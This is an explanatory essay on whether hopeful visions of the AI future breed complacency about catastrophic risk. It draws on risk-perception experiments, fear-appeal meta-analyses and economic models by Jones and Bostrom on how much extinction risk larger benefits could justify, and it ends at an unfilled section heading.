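# Do Positive Visions of the AI Future Breed Complacency About Catastrophic Risk?

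## The worry, the reply and what would count as evidence

A positive vision of artificial intelligence is a concrete, appealing description of a world in which advanced AI has turned out well. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, published essays of this kind in 2024 and 2025, describing cured diseases and material abundance. Suppose that someone who thinks AI might end in disaster, and who has been meaning to write to her member of parliament about the danger, reads such an essay. People who take that danger seriously disagree about what she does next. Some expect the letter to become less of a priority for her, because the future now looks bright and capable people seem to be taking care of it. Others expect her to write it, because she has seen what there is to lose, and to still be writing such letters in five years.

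The disagreement is older than the current generation of AI. In 2014 Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used AI's potential benefits as an argument against complacency in a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They listed an end to war, disease and poverty among the things AI might bring, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. The article's second title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, appears in *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

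### Terms

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The last two are also called existential risks. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and that a global catastrophe, in the usual loose sense, need only do serious damage to human well-being worldwide.

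Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Rudolf and Florence, two bloggers who wrote their own positive vision of the AI future, distinguish alignment from control, which means stopping a system from doing things people don't want. They consider both to be unsolved technical problems.

Two Oxford researchers, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), introduced existential hope in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* as the counterpart of existential risk. They defined existential hope as the chance of an event after which the expected value of the future is much greater than before. This definition is demanding, and their main example was the origin of life. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that runs an existential hope programme, uses the phrase far more loosely, for the view that people should describe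 and work towards very good futures as well as avoid very bad ones. The present dispute is about this looser idea.

Complacency, the hardest of these terms to apply, means less concern, or less protective effort, than a person's own evidence warrants. Suppose the letter-writer put the chance of catastrophe at 10% before reading the essay and now puts it at 5%. She has become complacent if nothing she learned from the essay bears on that number, but not if it contained a good argument that alignment is easier than she had supposed. She has probably also become complacent if she still says 10% but gives up on the letter. To show that lower concern after a hopeful text is complacency, a study must therefore also show that the text gave readers no good reason for the change.

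A person can become complacent without being persuaded by an argument. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) admits that he is upbeat by temperament and feels drawn to whichever beliefs about AI suit the kind of person he wants to be. An attractive vision of the future could strengthen that tendency by making optimistic beliefs more pleasant to hold.

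### Three claims inside the worry

The worry contains three claims, about urgency, alignment and diverted effort, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The urgency claim is that a reader who has pictured the good outcome feels less need to act now against the bad one. Mudd's essay *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026) describes one way this could happen. In her account, the good future is described vividly, with diseases cured and humanity leaving Earth, while loss of control over a superintelligence is discussed in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. Readers can therefore picture the good future but can only recite what they have been told about the bad one. She takes the idea from Günther Anders, a philosopher who argued after Hiroshima that human beings could now produce more than they could imagine, a difference he called the "Promethean gap". This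 is plausible, but Mudd is interpreting a culture and did not measure any readers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, warned in 2022 that too vivid a picture of disaster makes people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and neglect its probability, so that they may turn against a technology altogether. If that is right, a vivid picture of a cure should also make people respond to how clearly they can see the outcome and stop asking how likely it is.

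Some writers use a positive vision of the future to argue that the danger is unreal. In *The death of humanity*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Messer (2026) denies that the death of humanity is coming and predicts "the most magical age in human history" instead. Readers who finish the article calmer may have been reassured by the denial rather than by the positive vision, which is a problem for any study that uses real texts.

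The claim about alignment is different, because a reader might stay very worried about AI and still come to believe that the technical problem is minor or already solved. The best discussion of this claim took place under the Future of Life Institute's January 2022 announcement of a worldbuilding contest. The institute offered $100,000 in prizes for plausible and aspirational worlds set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Entrants had to assume that no major war or global catastrophe had happened. In a comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worried that the contest would become a tool for self-deception. He argued that whether AI goes well depends partly on things nobody can change, such as how hard alignment turns out to be, and that writers who must deliver a good ending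 will assume those things are favorable. He compared the contest to asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. People would write about a less infectious virus and masks that worked better than real ones, and policies based on the stories would fail.

Kokotajlo did not object to the optimism itself. He wanted entrants to start from realistic conditions and show what people could do to reach a good end from there, however difficult. The contest form went some way towards this by requiring every entrant to explain, in under 250 words, how AGI had stayed safe and controlled. Even so, one finalist later reported that the entries were gloomy about megacorporations and the climate but mostly not about alignment, and that many contestants did not seem to realise alignment was a hard problem. Anyone can therefore partly check whether a vision treats alignment as solved by reading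 it, but establishing what readers infer from it requires evidence from readers.

The third claim is that positive visions divert money, careers and attention from reducing risk. In an October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elteerkers and Skoglund give arguments on both sides (elteerkers is the username of the person who runs Foresight's existential hope programme, which the post discloses). They suggest that hopeful messages might attract people who underrate the difficulties and then spend resources on ineffective projects or speed up AI development. They also hope the same messages would reach technologists who now ignore safety. Recruiting those technologists would take nothing away from risk reduction. So we can't learn much about diversion by counting the people who work on good futures unless we also know what they would otherwise have been doing.

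A parallel claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this, and the University of Zurich reports that people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained aware of present threats. This is some evidence against the assumption that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI to divide among topics. It is less relevant to budgets, since a foundation can't spend the same money on two topics.

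### Two replies

Defenders of positive visions make two points that people often treat as one. The first is that hope keeps people engaged. Anders Sandberg, who has spent much of his career on existential risk, said in an interview quoted by elteerkers and Skoglund that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". Rudolf and Florence argue that people need a target to aim for, and that a shared picture of success lets them work towards it together. elteerkers and Skoglund add that several early thinkers about existential risk, including Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, were transhumanists, people who hoped that technology would greatly improve the human condition. They infer that a sense of how much was at stake drove these thinkers' concern.

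The inference is reasonable but limited, because it rests on a handful of unusual people. Nobody has a list of the transhumanists who read the same visions and never thought about the risk. elteerkers and Skoglund also see how hope could backfire, since people who expect a wonderful future may lose heart when progress stalls.

The other reply concerns fatalism, the belief that the outcome is settled and effort makes no difference. On this account, despair threatens risk reduction more than comfort does, because people who encounter only dystopias conclude that nothing can be done and so do nothing. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, defends the programme partly as a way to "engage with the possibility that we may not be doomed". This reply leads to a narrower prediction than the one about engagement. A positive vision should help most among people who already rate the danger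 high and their own influence low, and should do little for a reader who has never worried about AI. The reply is also incomplete, because someone can see that a good future is possible without believing that their own letter, vote or research project would help to bring it about.

The worry and these replies can both be partly right. A positive vision could lower a researcher's sense of urgency this week and also be the reason she is still in the field ten years later. Much of the dispute may be about which effect is larger, and for whom.

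### Readers and messages

The public, policymakers, safety researchers and AI company staff know different amounts about AI risk, and a small survey shows how much that can matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave 89 people the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The event was a warning, its audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group, so the result does not directly show how people respond to positive visions. But if a warning raises newcomers' estimates more easily than experts', a positive vision may also lower them more easily.

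For the public, the claims about urgency and alignment matter most. Safety researchers already know that alignment is unsolved, and an essay is unlikely to persuade them otherwise, but hope might affect whether they stay in the field. Positive visions may influence policymakers by changing which options seem natural to them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues from a close reading of three manifesto-like works from rival camps that narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide. A close reading can show what a narrative assumes, but not whether any official acted on it.

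Staff at AI companies are a special case because they can work on building AI as well as on making it safe, and a vision that motivates them may increase both kinds of work. Warnings can have the same effect. Rudolf and Florence mention that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, with getting him interested in the subject.

Messages differ as much as readers do, and studies often lump together three kinds that have little in common: a hopeful tone, a list of benefits and a full picture of a future society. A message can be hopeful without describing the future. Mudd discusses a *New York Times* editorial headed "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again", which is optimistic about people's ability to restrain a dangerous technology and assumes that the danger is real. A list of benefits, such as the one in the 2014 article, names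 good outcomes without saying how anyone reaches them. A full picture of a future society has to be consistent. Entrants to the worldbuilding contest wrote a year-by-year timeline, two short stories about a day in 2045 and answers to fourteen questions on matters from arms races to life expectancy. By contrast, Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* invited positive visions in the form of a meme, which has no room to explain how AI stayed under control.

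Because of this distinction, an experiment in which a hopeful tone makes people more willing to act is weak evidence about the effect of an essay about the end of disease. The tone may have worked by expressing confidence in human effort, which the essay may not mention. Messages also differ in whether they describe the danger. Rudolf and Florence include a section on risks up to and including extinction, while Messer denies those risks.

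### What would count as evidence

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign people to read a positive vision, a neutral text of the same length, or the same vision with an honest passage on how alignment might fail. They would then ask participants how likely and how urgent they think a catastrophe is, and whether they believe alignment is solved. They would also offer participants a chance to give up money or time, such as by donating part of their payment or writing the letter. They would follow up some months later, because the reply about engagement concerns effects over years.

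*The As-If Machine* (2026) comes close in design, though its subject is different. In two pre-registered experiments (the analysis was fixed in advance), participants worked with an AI system to imagine a personal episode from a future in which a long-term risk mattered. Others read a vignette by an expert or wrote about something unrelated. Compared with the vignette, the imagined episodes made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). Attitudes to policy shifted much less evenly, by 0.54 standard deviations against the vignette on protecting satellites from cyberattack but only 0.16 on science funding. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage, and ideology explained more of people's views on it. By late 2026 AI risk looks more like science funding in that respect, which is a reason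 to expect modest effects from any single essay. The uneven results are also a reason not to treat a change in how the future feels as a change in what people will support, let alone do.

Other kinds of evidence answer parts of the question. Psychological theory can suggest how a vision might affect a reader, but there are plausible mechanisms for both more and less complacency. Experiments on personal goals or climate change establish cause and effect, but not for AI, and usually over short periods. Surveys can show whether people who are hopeful about AI worry less about it, but not which attitude came first or whether trust in technology produced both. The essays themselves show what their authors say about alignment. A historical precedent such as Atoms for Peace, the American campaign of the 1950s for civilian nuclear technology, had real consequences over decades, but we can't observe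 what would have happened without it. Records of grants and careers bear most directly on diversion, though they show only where the money and the people went.

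## How a picture of a good future could lower or raise effort

### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe, though the two judgements ought to be separate. In practice, risk and benefit tend to rise together, because people rarely put up with a dangerous activity that brings them nothing. Yet people tend to rate smoking and food additives as risky and not very useful, and vaccines and X-rays as useful and not very risky. The psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that this pattern followed people's general liking for each activity. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it. The paper named this shortcut the affect heuristic ("affect"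 is the psychologists' word for feeling).

One of their experiments closely resembles reading a positive vision. They asked 213 students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, gave them a short text about each, and asked again. Some students read only about benefits. Their text on nuclear power described an almost unlimited supply of electricity that did not depend on foreign oil, and left out accidents and waste. The researchers told these students that there were risks, which the text would not cover. On average, the students still lowered their risk ratings for all three technologies.

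Individual students were less consistent. Across all versions, for and against, the text changed the rating it was meant to change in only half the cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction the rest of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about high benefits lowered their ratings of risk by 0.62 points on the ten-point scale. Those who read that the benefits were small were expected to raise their ratings of risk, but they lowered them slightly, by 0.14 points. Since nobody read a neutral text, a little of the 0.62 may come from answering the same question twice. Efendic and colleagues also warn that neither they nor the original team showed that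 feeling causes the effect; people may just take "risky" as another word for "bad".

This is good evidence for the claim about urgency. A text about electricity supply gives readers no reason to think reactors are safer, so the drop in concern fits the definition of complacency. The mistake would be worse with AI, because a system able to cure most diseases would have to be very powerful, and power is much of what makes a misaligned system dangerous. But the students rated general riskiness, minutes after reading about familiar technologies. Nobody asked them about extinction or asked them to do anything. The replication also had a group of 192 people who read about risks and benefits together, as readers of an honest positive vision would. Efendic and colleagues excluded them, because with a mixed text they couldn't tell whether information about one changes judgements of the other.

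### Outcomes that are easy to picture

A vivid description may also make what it describes seem more likely to readers. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A reader who can easily picture a world without cancer may therefore think that world more likely, and human extinction less likely, since the two can't coexist.

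Detail makes this worse, because each added detail makes a scene easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. A story with ten developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has about a 35% chance of happening in full. The year-by-year timelines in the Future of Life Institute's contest contained many more than ten developments.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Finucane and colleagues mention ease of imagining as a known cue people use to judge probability, but did not test it. Efendic and colleagues cite later work in which changing what people recalled affected their judgements of risk more than changing how they felt. The mechanism also applies to bad futures. In *The As-If Machine*, imagining a long-term risk made it feel closer. So the mechanism should lower concern only where the good future is easier to picture than the catastrophe, which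 is what Mudd complains of.

### The dropped condition

Many positive visions are conditional. The rules of the worldbuilding contest, for instance, excluded a global catastrophe. Suppose that alignment succeeds with probability 0.6, and that the future is good with probability 0.8 if alignment succeeds and never good if it fails. The chance of a good future is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. A reader who reads a vision that assumes alignment succeeded, and forgets the assumption, puts the chance of a good future at 0.8. Her estimate of the chance that things go wrong has fallen from 0.52 to 0.2, though she has learned nothing about alignment.

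The error also hides the value of work on alignment. Work that raised the chance of alignment from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the chance of a good future from 0.48 to 0.56. But that work seems to add nothing to a reader who has dropped the condition, because she is picturing a world where alignment has already succeeded. Readers could therefore come to treat alignment as solved even though no one told them it was.

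Researchers could easily study how often readers make this mistake by asking the same people how likely alignment is to succeed and how likely the future is to be good. Anyone who thinks a good future requires alignment, but answers 0.6 for alignment and 0.8 for a good future, has forgotten that the good future depends on alignment succeeding. Probably few safety researchers would make this mistake, but newcomers might well.

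### More to lose

A better future also means a greater loss if it never comes. A commenter on *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the size of that loss. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, or some 10,000 human lifetimes. By the commenter's reasoning, extinction is therefore about 10,000 times as bad as a disaster that kills almost everyone but leaves a few people to rebuild, so a 0.01% chance of extinction is as bad as the certainty of such a disaster. For anyone who expects humanity to settle the galaxy, the commenter multiplies the loss by roughly another ten billion. The commenter adds that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, are techno-optimists in this sense, and that people outside their circle tend not to realize it.

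Another commenter replied that most people don't reason this way. Someone who cares mainly about the people close to them might count extinction as the loss of about 100 close relatives. By the commenter's rough arithmetic, a 0.01% chance of that over twenty years is a hundredth of one expected death, which is less worrying than driving. If so, a vision of a galactic civilisation will raise the stakes only for readers who already care about the distant future. A cure for a disease that runs in the reader's family could raise them for almost anyone, but it might also make the reader willing to accept more danger to get it.

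### Fear, hope and whether anything can be done

Hope may also raise efficacy, the belief that a protective action is possible and would work. The standard theory here is the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1992) proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why frightening messages sometimes fail. In this model, a person judges how serious a threat is and how likely it is to reach her. If the threat frightens her, she also judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she tries to control the danger; otherwise, she controls her fear. ORAU's short guide for people who write about health, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, explains that people who see nothing they can do distance themselves from the risk emotionally or deny it.

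The woman who has been meaning to write to her member of parliament can surely write the letter, so her self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is harder, because she has to believe that governments can make AI safer and that letters influence them. An essay in which scientists and their machines cure cancer gives her no reason to believe either, and may leave her with no part to play. If it also calms her, she no longer has a reason even to control her fear. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* instead gives reasons for hope that might "offer some directions to move in". Its author considers despair useless, and moved to San Francisco to work at Anthropic before finishing a PhD because the risk seemed so urgent.

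The theory supports the reply about fatalism, but tests have given little support to its strongest claim, that fear without efficacy backfires. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. People who saw a frightening message moved towards its recommendations by 0.29 standard deviations more than people who saw a milder message or none (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy, but those without one did not backfire on average. Results varied widely between studies. In one, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81).

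*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to separate the effect of telling people that a recommended action works from the effect of telling them that they can do it. Frightening messages shifted intentions and behaviour by 0.35 standard deviations when they included a statement that the action works, and by 0.18 when they did not. Assuring people that they could do it made no difference, though only one study varied the two kinds of assurance independently.

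Four fifths of these messages were about health, where people can protect themselves by getting a vaccine or wearing a condom. In the 11 comparisons on environmental and social concerns, the effect was only 0.06. AI risk is more like these concerns than like health risks, because one person's action barely changes the outcome. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covers 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart led to no more tetanus vaccinations than a plain one.

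A warning about AI that offers no remedy is probably better than silence, and defenders of positive visions can't assume that it paralyses people. A warning that also shows that a remedy works may be about twice as effective, but a picture of a good future may or may not include that information.

### When the two effects meet

A single story can make the future look both more valuable, which raises effort, and more certain, which lowers it. A small model illustrates how these effects trade off, using numbers that do not come from data.

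Suppose a reader thinks the good future is worth V to her and will arrive with probability p0 if she does nothing. Each unit of effort costs her 1, and effort x reduces the chance of failure with diminishing returns, so that the probability of success is

P(x) = 1 − (1 − p0)e^(−x)

She chooses the x that makes V × P(x) − x as large as possible. A little more effort is worth making as long as V(1 − p0)e^(−x), the gain per extra unit, is greater than the cost of 1. She therefore stops at

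x = ln(V(1 − p0))

and makes no effort at all if V(1 − p0) is 1 or less. The table follows her through a story that makes the future look better and then also makes success look likelier. The last column gives the real chance of failure if p0 is in fact 0.5 throughout.

| What she believes | V | p0 | Best effort | Real chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 10 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 10% |
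| The future looks better | 15 | 0.5 | 2.01 | 7% |
| Success also looks likelier | 15 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 17% |

When V is 15, the break-even value of p0 is 0.67. The story raises her effort if p0 is below that value and lowers it if p0 is above. If p0 really is 0.8, doing less is sensible and she isn't complacent. If it is actually 0.5, she cares more about the future than before, but her reduced effort makes her more likely to lose it.

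The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of which mechanism matters most. Efendic and colleagues found that judged risk fell by 0.62 points, about 7% of their scale. If that meant seven percentage points of probability, which is a crude conversion, p0 would rise from 0.5 to 0.57, and effort would still increase if the story raised V by more than about 16%. Dropping the condition is far more damaging because it moves p0 from 0.48 to 0.8. The future would then have to look 2.6 times as valuable just to keep effort the same.

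The model can account for efficacy by replacing e^(−x) with e^(−ax), where a is how effective she thinks effort is. Her best effort is then ln(aV(1 − p0))/a. If V is 10 and p0 is 0.5, a fatalist who puts a at 0.2 makes no effort. If hope raises a to 0.5, her effort rises to 1.83, but at a = 2 it falls to 1.15, because she thinks a little effort achieves a lot. This agrees with the narrow prediction from the reply about fatalism.

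The model omits the possibility, raised by research on positive fantasies, that enjoying an imagined success reduces the energy to pursue it. It also treats the reader as if she alone decided the outcome, though she shares it with eight billion people. If she does write the letter, a private calculation of this kind is unlikely to be the reason.

### The LessWrong argument about optimism

People who work on AI risk have had a version of this argument. In late 2023 the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope started an initiative called AI Optimism and argued that AI is easy to control. In *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, von Wendt (2023), a novelist who worries about AI, responded more to the name than to the arguments. He defined optimism as a bias toward giving good outcomes more weight than their expected value and bad outcomes less.

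He thinks this bias is useful when there is little to lose. After publishers rejected his first three novels, he wrote a fourth, which became a bestseller. Had it failed, he would have lost only some spare time. He would like safety researchers to be similarly optimistic about their own methods, since they risk only their time and might solve alignment. He thinks the reverse about racing to build AGI in the hope of controlling it, which he compares to assuming that an unknown mushroom is good to eat. He also thinks optimism is contagious, especially among politicians, because voters like it. In the model's terms, he is content for people to overrate a but not p0. His own experience fits this, since he had lost much of his hope of influencing German policy and found it increasingly hard to do anything about the risk.

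Belrose objected that by "optimism" she and Pope meant a belief that alignment is easy, together with some ethical and political values, not a bias. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, a commenter called titotal made the same point, comparing the word to being optimistic about a relationship. Von Wendt answered that even people who honestly believe this should add "massive caveats". titotal called this a selective demand and asked whether he would require the same of pessimists. Another objection was that people who become AI safety experts are more pessimistic than others to begin with, so their agreement counts for less.

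titotal is right about Belrose and Pope. Von Wendt had explicitly left their arguments to others, so he was in no position to call their conclusion biased, and if the arguments are good, people who relax after reading them are not complacent. He conceded that pessimists, himself included, may be biased too, but maintained that with stakes like these it is better to err on the side of caution. The model gives him some support. With V at 15, a reader who believes p0 is 0.8 when it is 0.5 loses 0.58 units of value through doing too little, while the opposite mistake costs 0.32 in wasted effort.

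Some of the hope on LessWrong is about how much safety work can help, not about how likely a good outcome is without it. In the discussion of *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, where commenters warned against complacency, one participant said the good news was that "AI control and automated alignment research seem very viable and important", but denied that this meant alignment would be solved by default.

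## How much danger a larger promised benefit can justify

### Accepting a risk without underestimating it

Suppose the letter-writer's mother has Alzheimer's disease. After reading an essay that promises a cure, the letter-writer still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but she abandons the letter because she now thinks the risk is worth taking. Abandoning it would usually be complacency, but she sees the danger as clearly as before and has decided to accept it.

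Telling her more about how alignment could fail won't change her mind if the 10% already allows for it. Anyone who wants her to write the letter has to argue about what the cure is worth, whether she could get it more safely by waiting, or whether she may accept the risk on other people's behalf. Researchers who only ask readers whether they want to slow AI down couldn't distinguish her from someone who has stopped believing in the danger. They would also need to ask readers how likely they think a catastrophe is and what chance of one they would accept.

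In the effort model, the reader could choose only how hard to work against the risk, so a more valuable future always justified more effort. Governments and companies also choose whether and when to build the technology. For them, a more valuable future can also be a reason to accept the risk of building it.

### Jones's model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones is an economist at Stanford, and a journal published the paper in 2024. In his first model, society has an AI that speeds up growth and chooses T, the number of years to run it. The other symbols are:

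- c, consumption per person, which starts at c0
- g, the yearly growth rate while the AI runs
- δ (delta), the chance of extinction in each year of use
- u(c), how good a year of life is for someone who consumes c, with death counted as zero

After T years, consumption is c0e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society picks the T that maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c0e^(gT))

Population size and the discounting of future years drop out, because Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once.

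Running the AI a little longer brings a chance δ of losing everything, which is worth u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the slope of u. Society should therefore stop when δu(c) = gc × u′(c), or

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

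Jones sets g at 10%, compared with the usual American growth rate of 2%, and tries 1% and 2% for δ, figures he calls "completely made up". If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5. The value of life, v, is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under log utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v rises by 4 when the logarithm of consumption rises by 4. Consumption must grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Jones also tries utility functions that flatten at high consumption. They flatten faster as the parameter γ (gamma) rises above 1, its value for log utility. With γ at 2, and today's consumption counted as 1, u(c) is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c −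 1. In that case, v reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, after 4.5 years and at a 4% risk. With γ at 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2% risk.

The results differ so much because the flatter utility functions have an upper limit and log utility does not. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Risking the 6 to gain at most 1 more is not worthwhile if the chance of losing it is above one in seven. With log utility, enough wealth can justify almost any risk.

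In a second model, all the danger comes at the moment society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. He considers both 10% growth and an immediate jump to infinite consumption. In some cases AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
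|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and longer lives | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and longer lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because another good year is worth about as much as the last one, whereas a tenth car adds little to a good year. Jones assumes a 1% annual death rate and discounts the future by another 1% a year. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone justifies a 25% risk, which is nearly all of the 26.5% in the last column.

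In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI only makes people richer. But when AI also lengthens lives and Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. This result assumes that a society that refuses the AI never lowers its death rate by other means. If ordinary medicine achieved the same reduction a century later, future generations would lose far less from the refusal. Jones also notes that he leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, and that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

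### Bostrom's argument about timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether to delay superintelligence, counting only people alive today, although his earlier work gave great weight to people who might live in the far future. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence that went well would permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, raising their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability x still raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

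The choice is really about when to launch, since safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's next model has a yearly death rate of m0 before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe at launch falls at a rate r. Setting the gain from another moment's wait equal to its cost shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

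(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The table gives the resulting waits for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are longest when progress is moderate. Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress keeps waits short because the work is soon done.

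The best time to launch changes as Bostrom adds complications to his analysis. If people discount later years by 3% a year, someone who faces a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should again launch at once. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

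### Objections

Most of the published criticism concerns the decision to count only people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse counting only living people as the whole of ethics, but thinks that view deserves some weight. He added that governments spend much more on current citizens than on distant generations. They do, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

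Another reader reran the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would launch after 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. So even a modest concern for future people removes most of the case for hurrying, though in the model about a quarter of people now alive would die during those 11 years.

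The model overestimates that loss. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, well below the model's 2.5%, because most people alive today are a long way from death. At a rate of 0.8%, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes about 19 years, or somewhat less after accounting for aging.

A different objection is that people want more than years of good life. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. He also predicted that people would drop the caveats and quote the paper as a general argument for speed. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, covered the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

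Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, but a surgeon asks the patient first. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with the passenger's family in the car, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone.

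The benefit Bostrom describes is much larger than five minutes, but his own analysis makes the problem of consent harder. He finds that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so any date exposes some people to a danger they would have good reason to refuse. When Kulveit complained that the patient's wishes were missing from the analysis, Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's objection. The letter-writer can accept a 10% risk for herself, and perhaps for her mother if her mother agrees, but not for her neighbours.

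The comparison with surgery also assumes that no other treatment is available. Several commenters suggested freezing people for later revival or doing medical research on ageing, and one complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such routes are to succeed. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer for safer AI, perhaps 50 years, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

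### Promising cures and promising wealth

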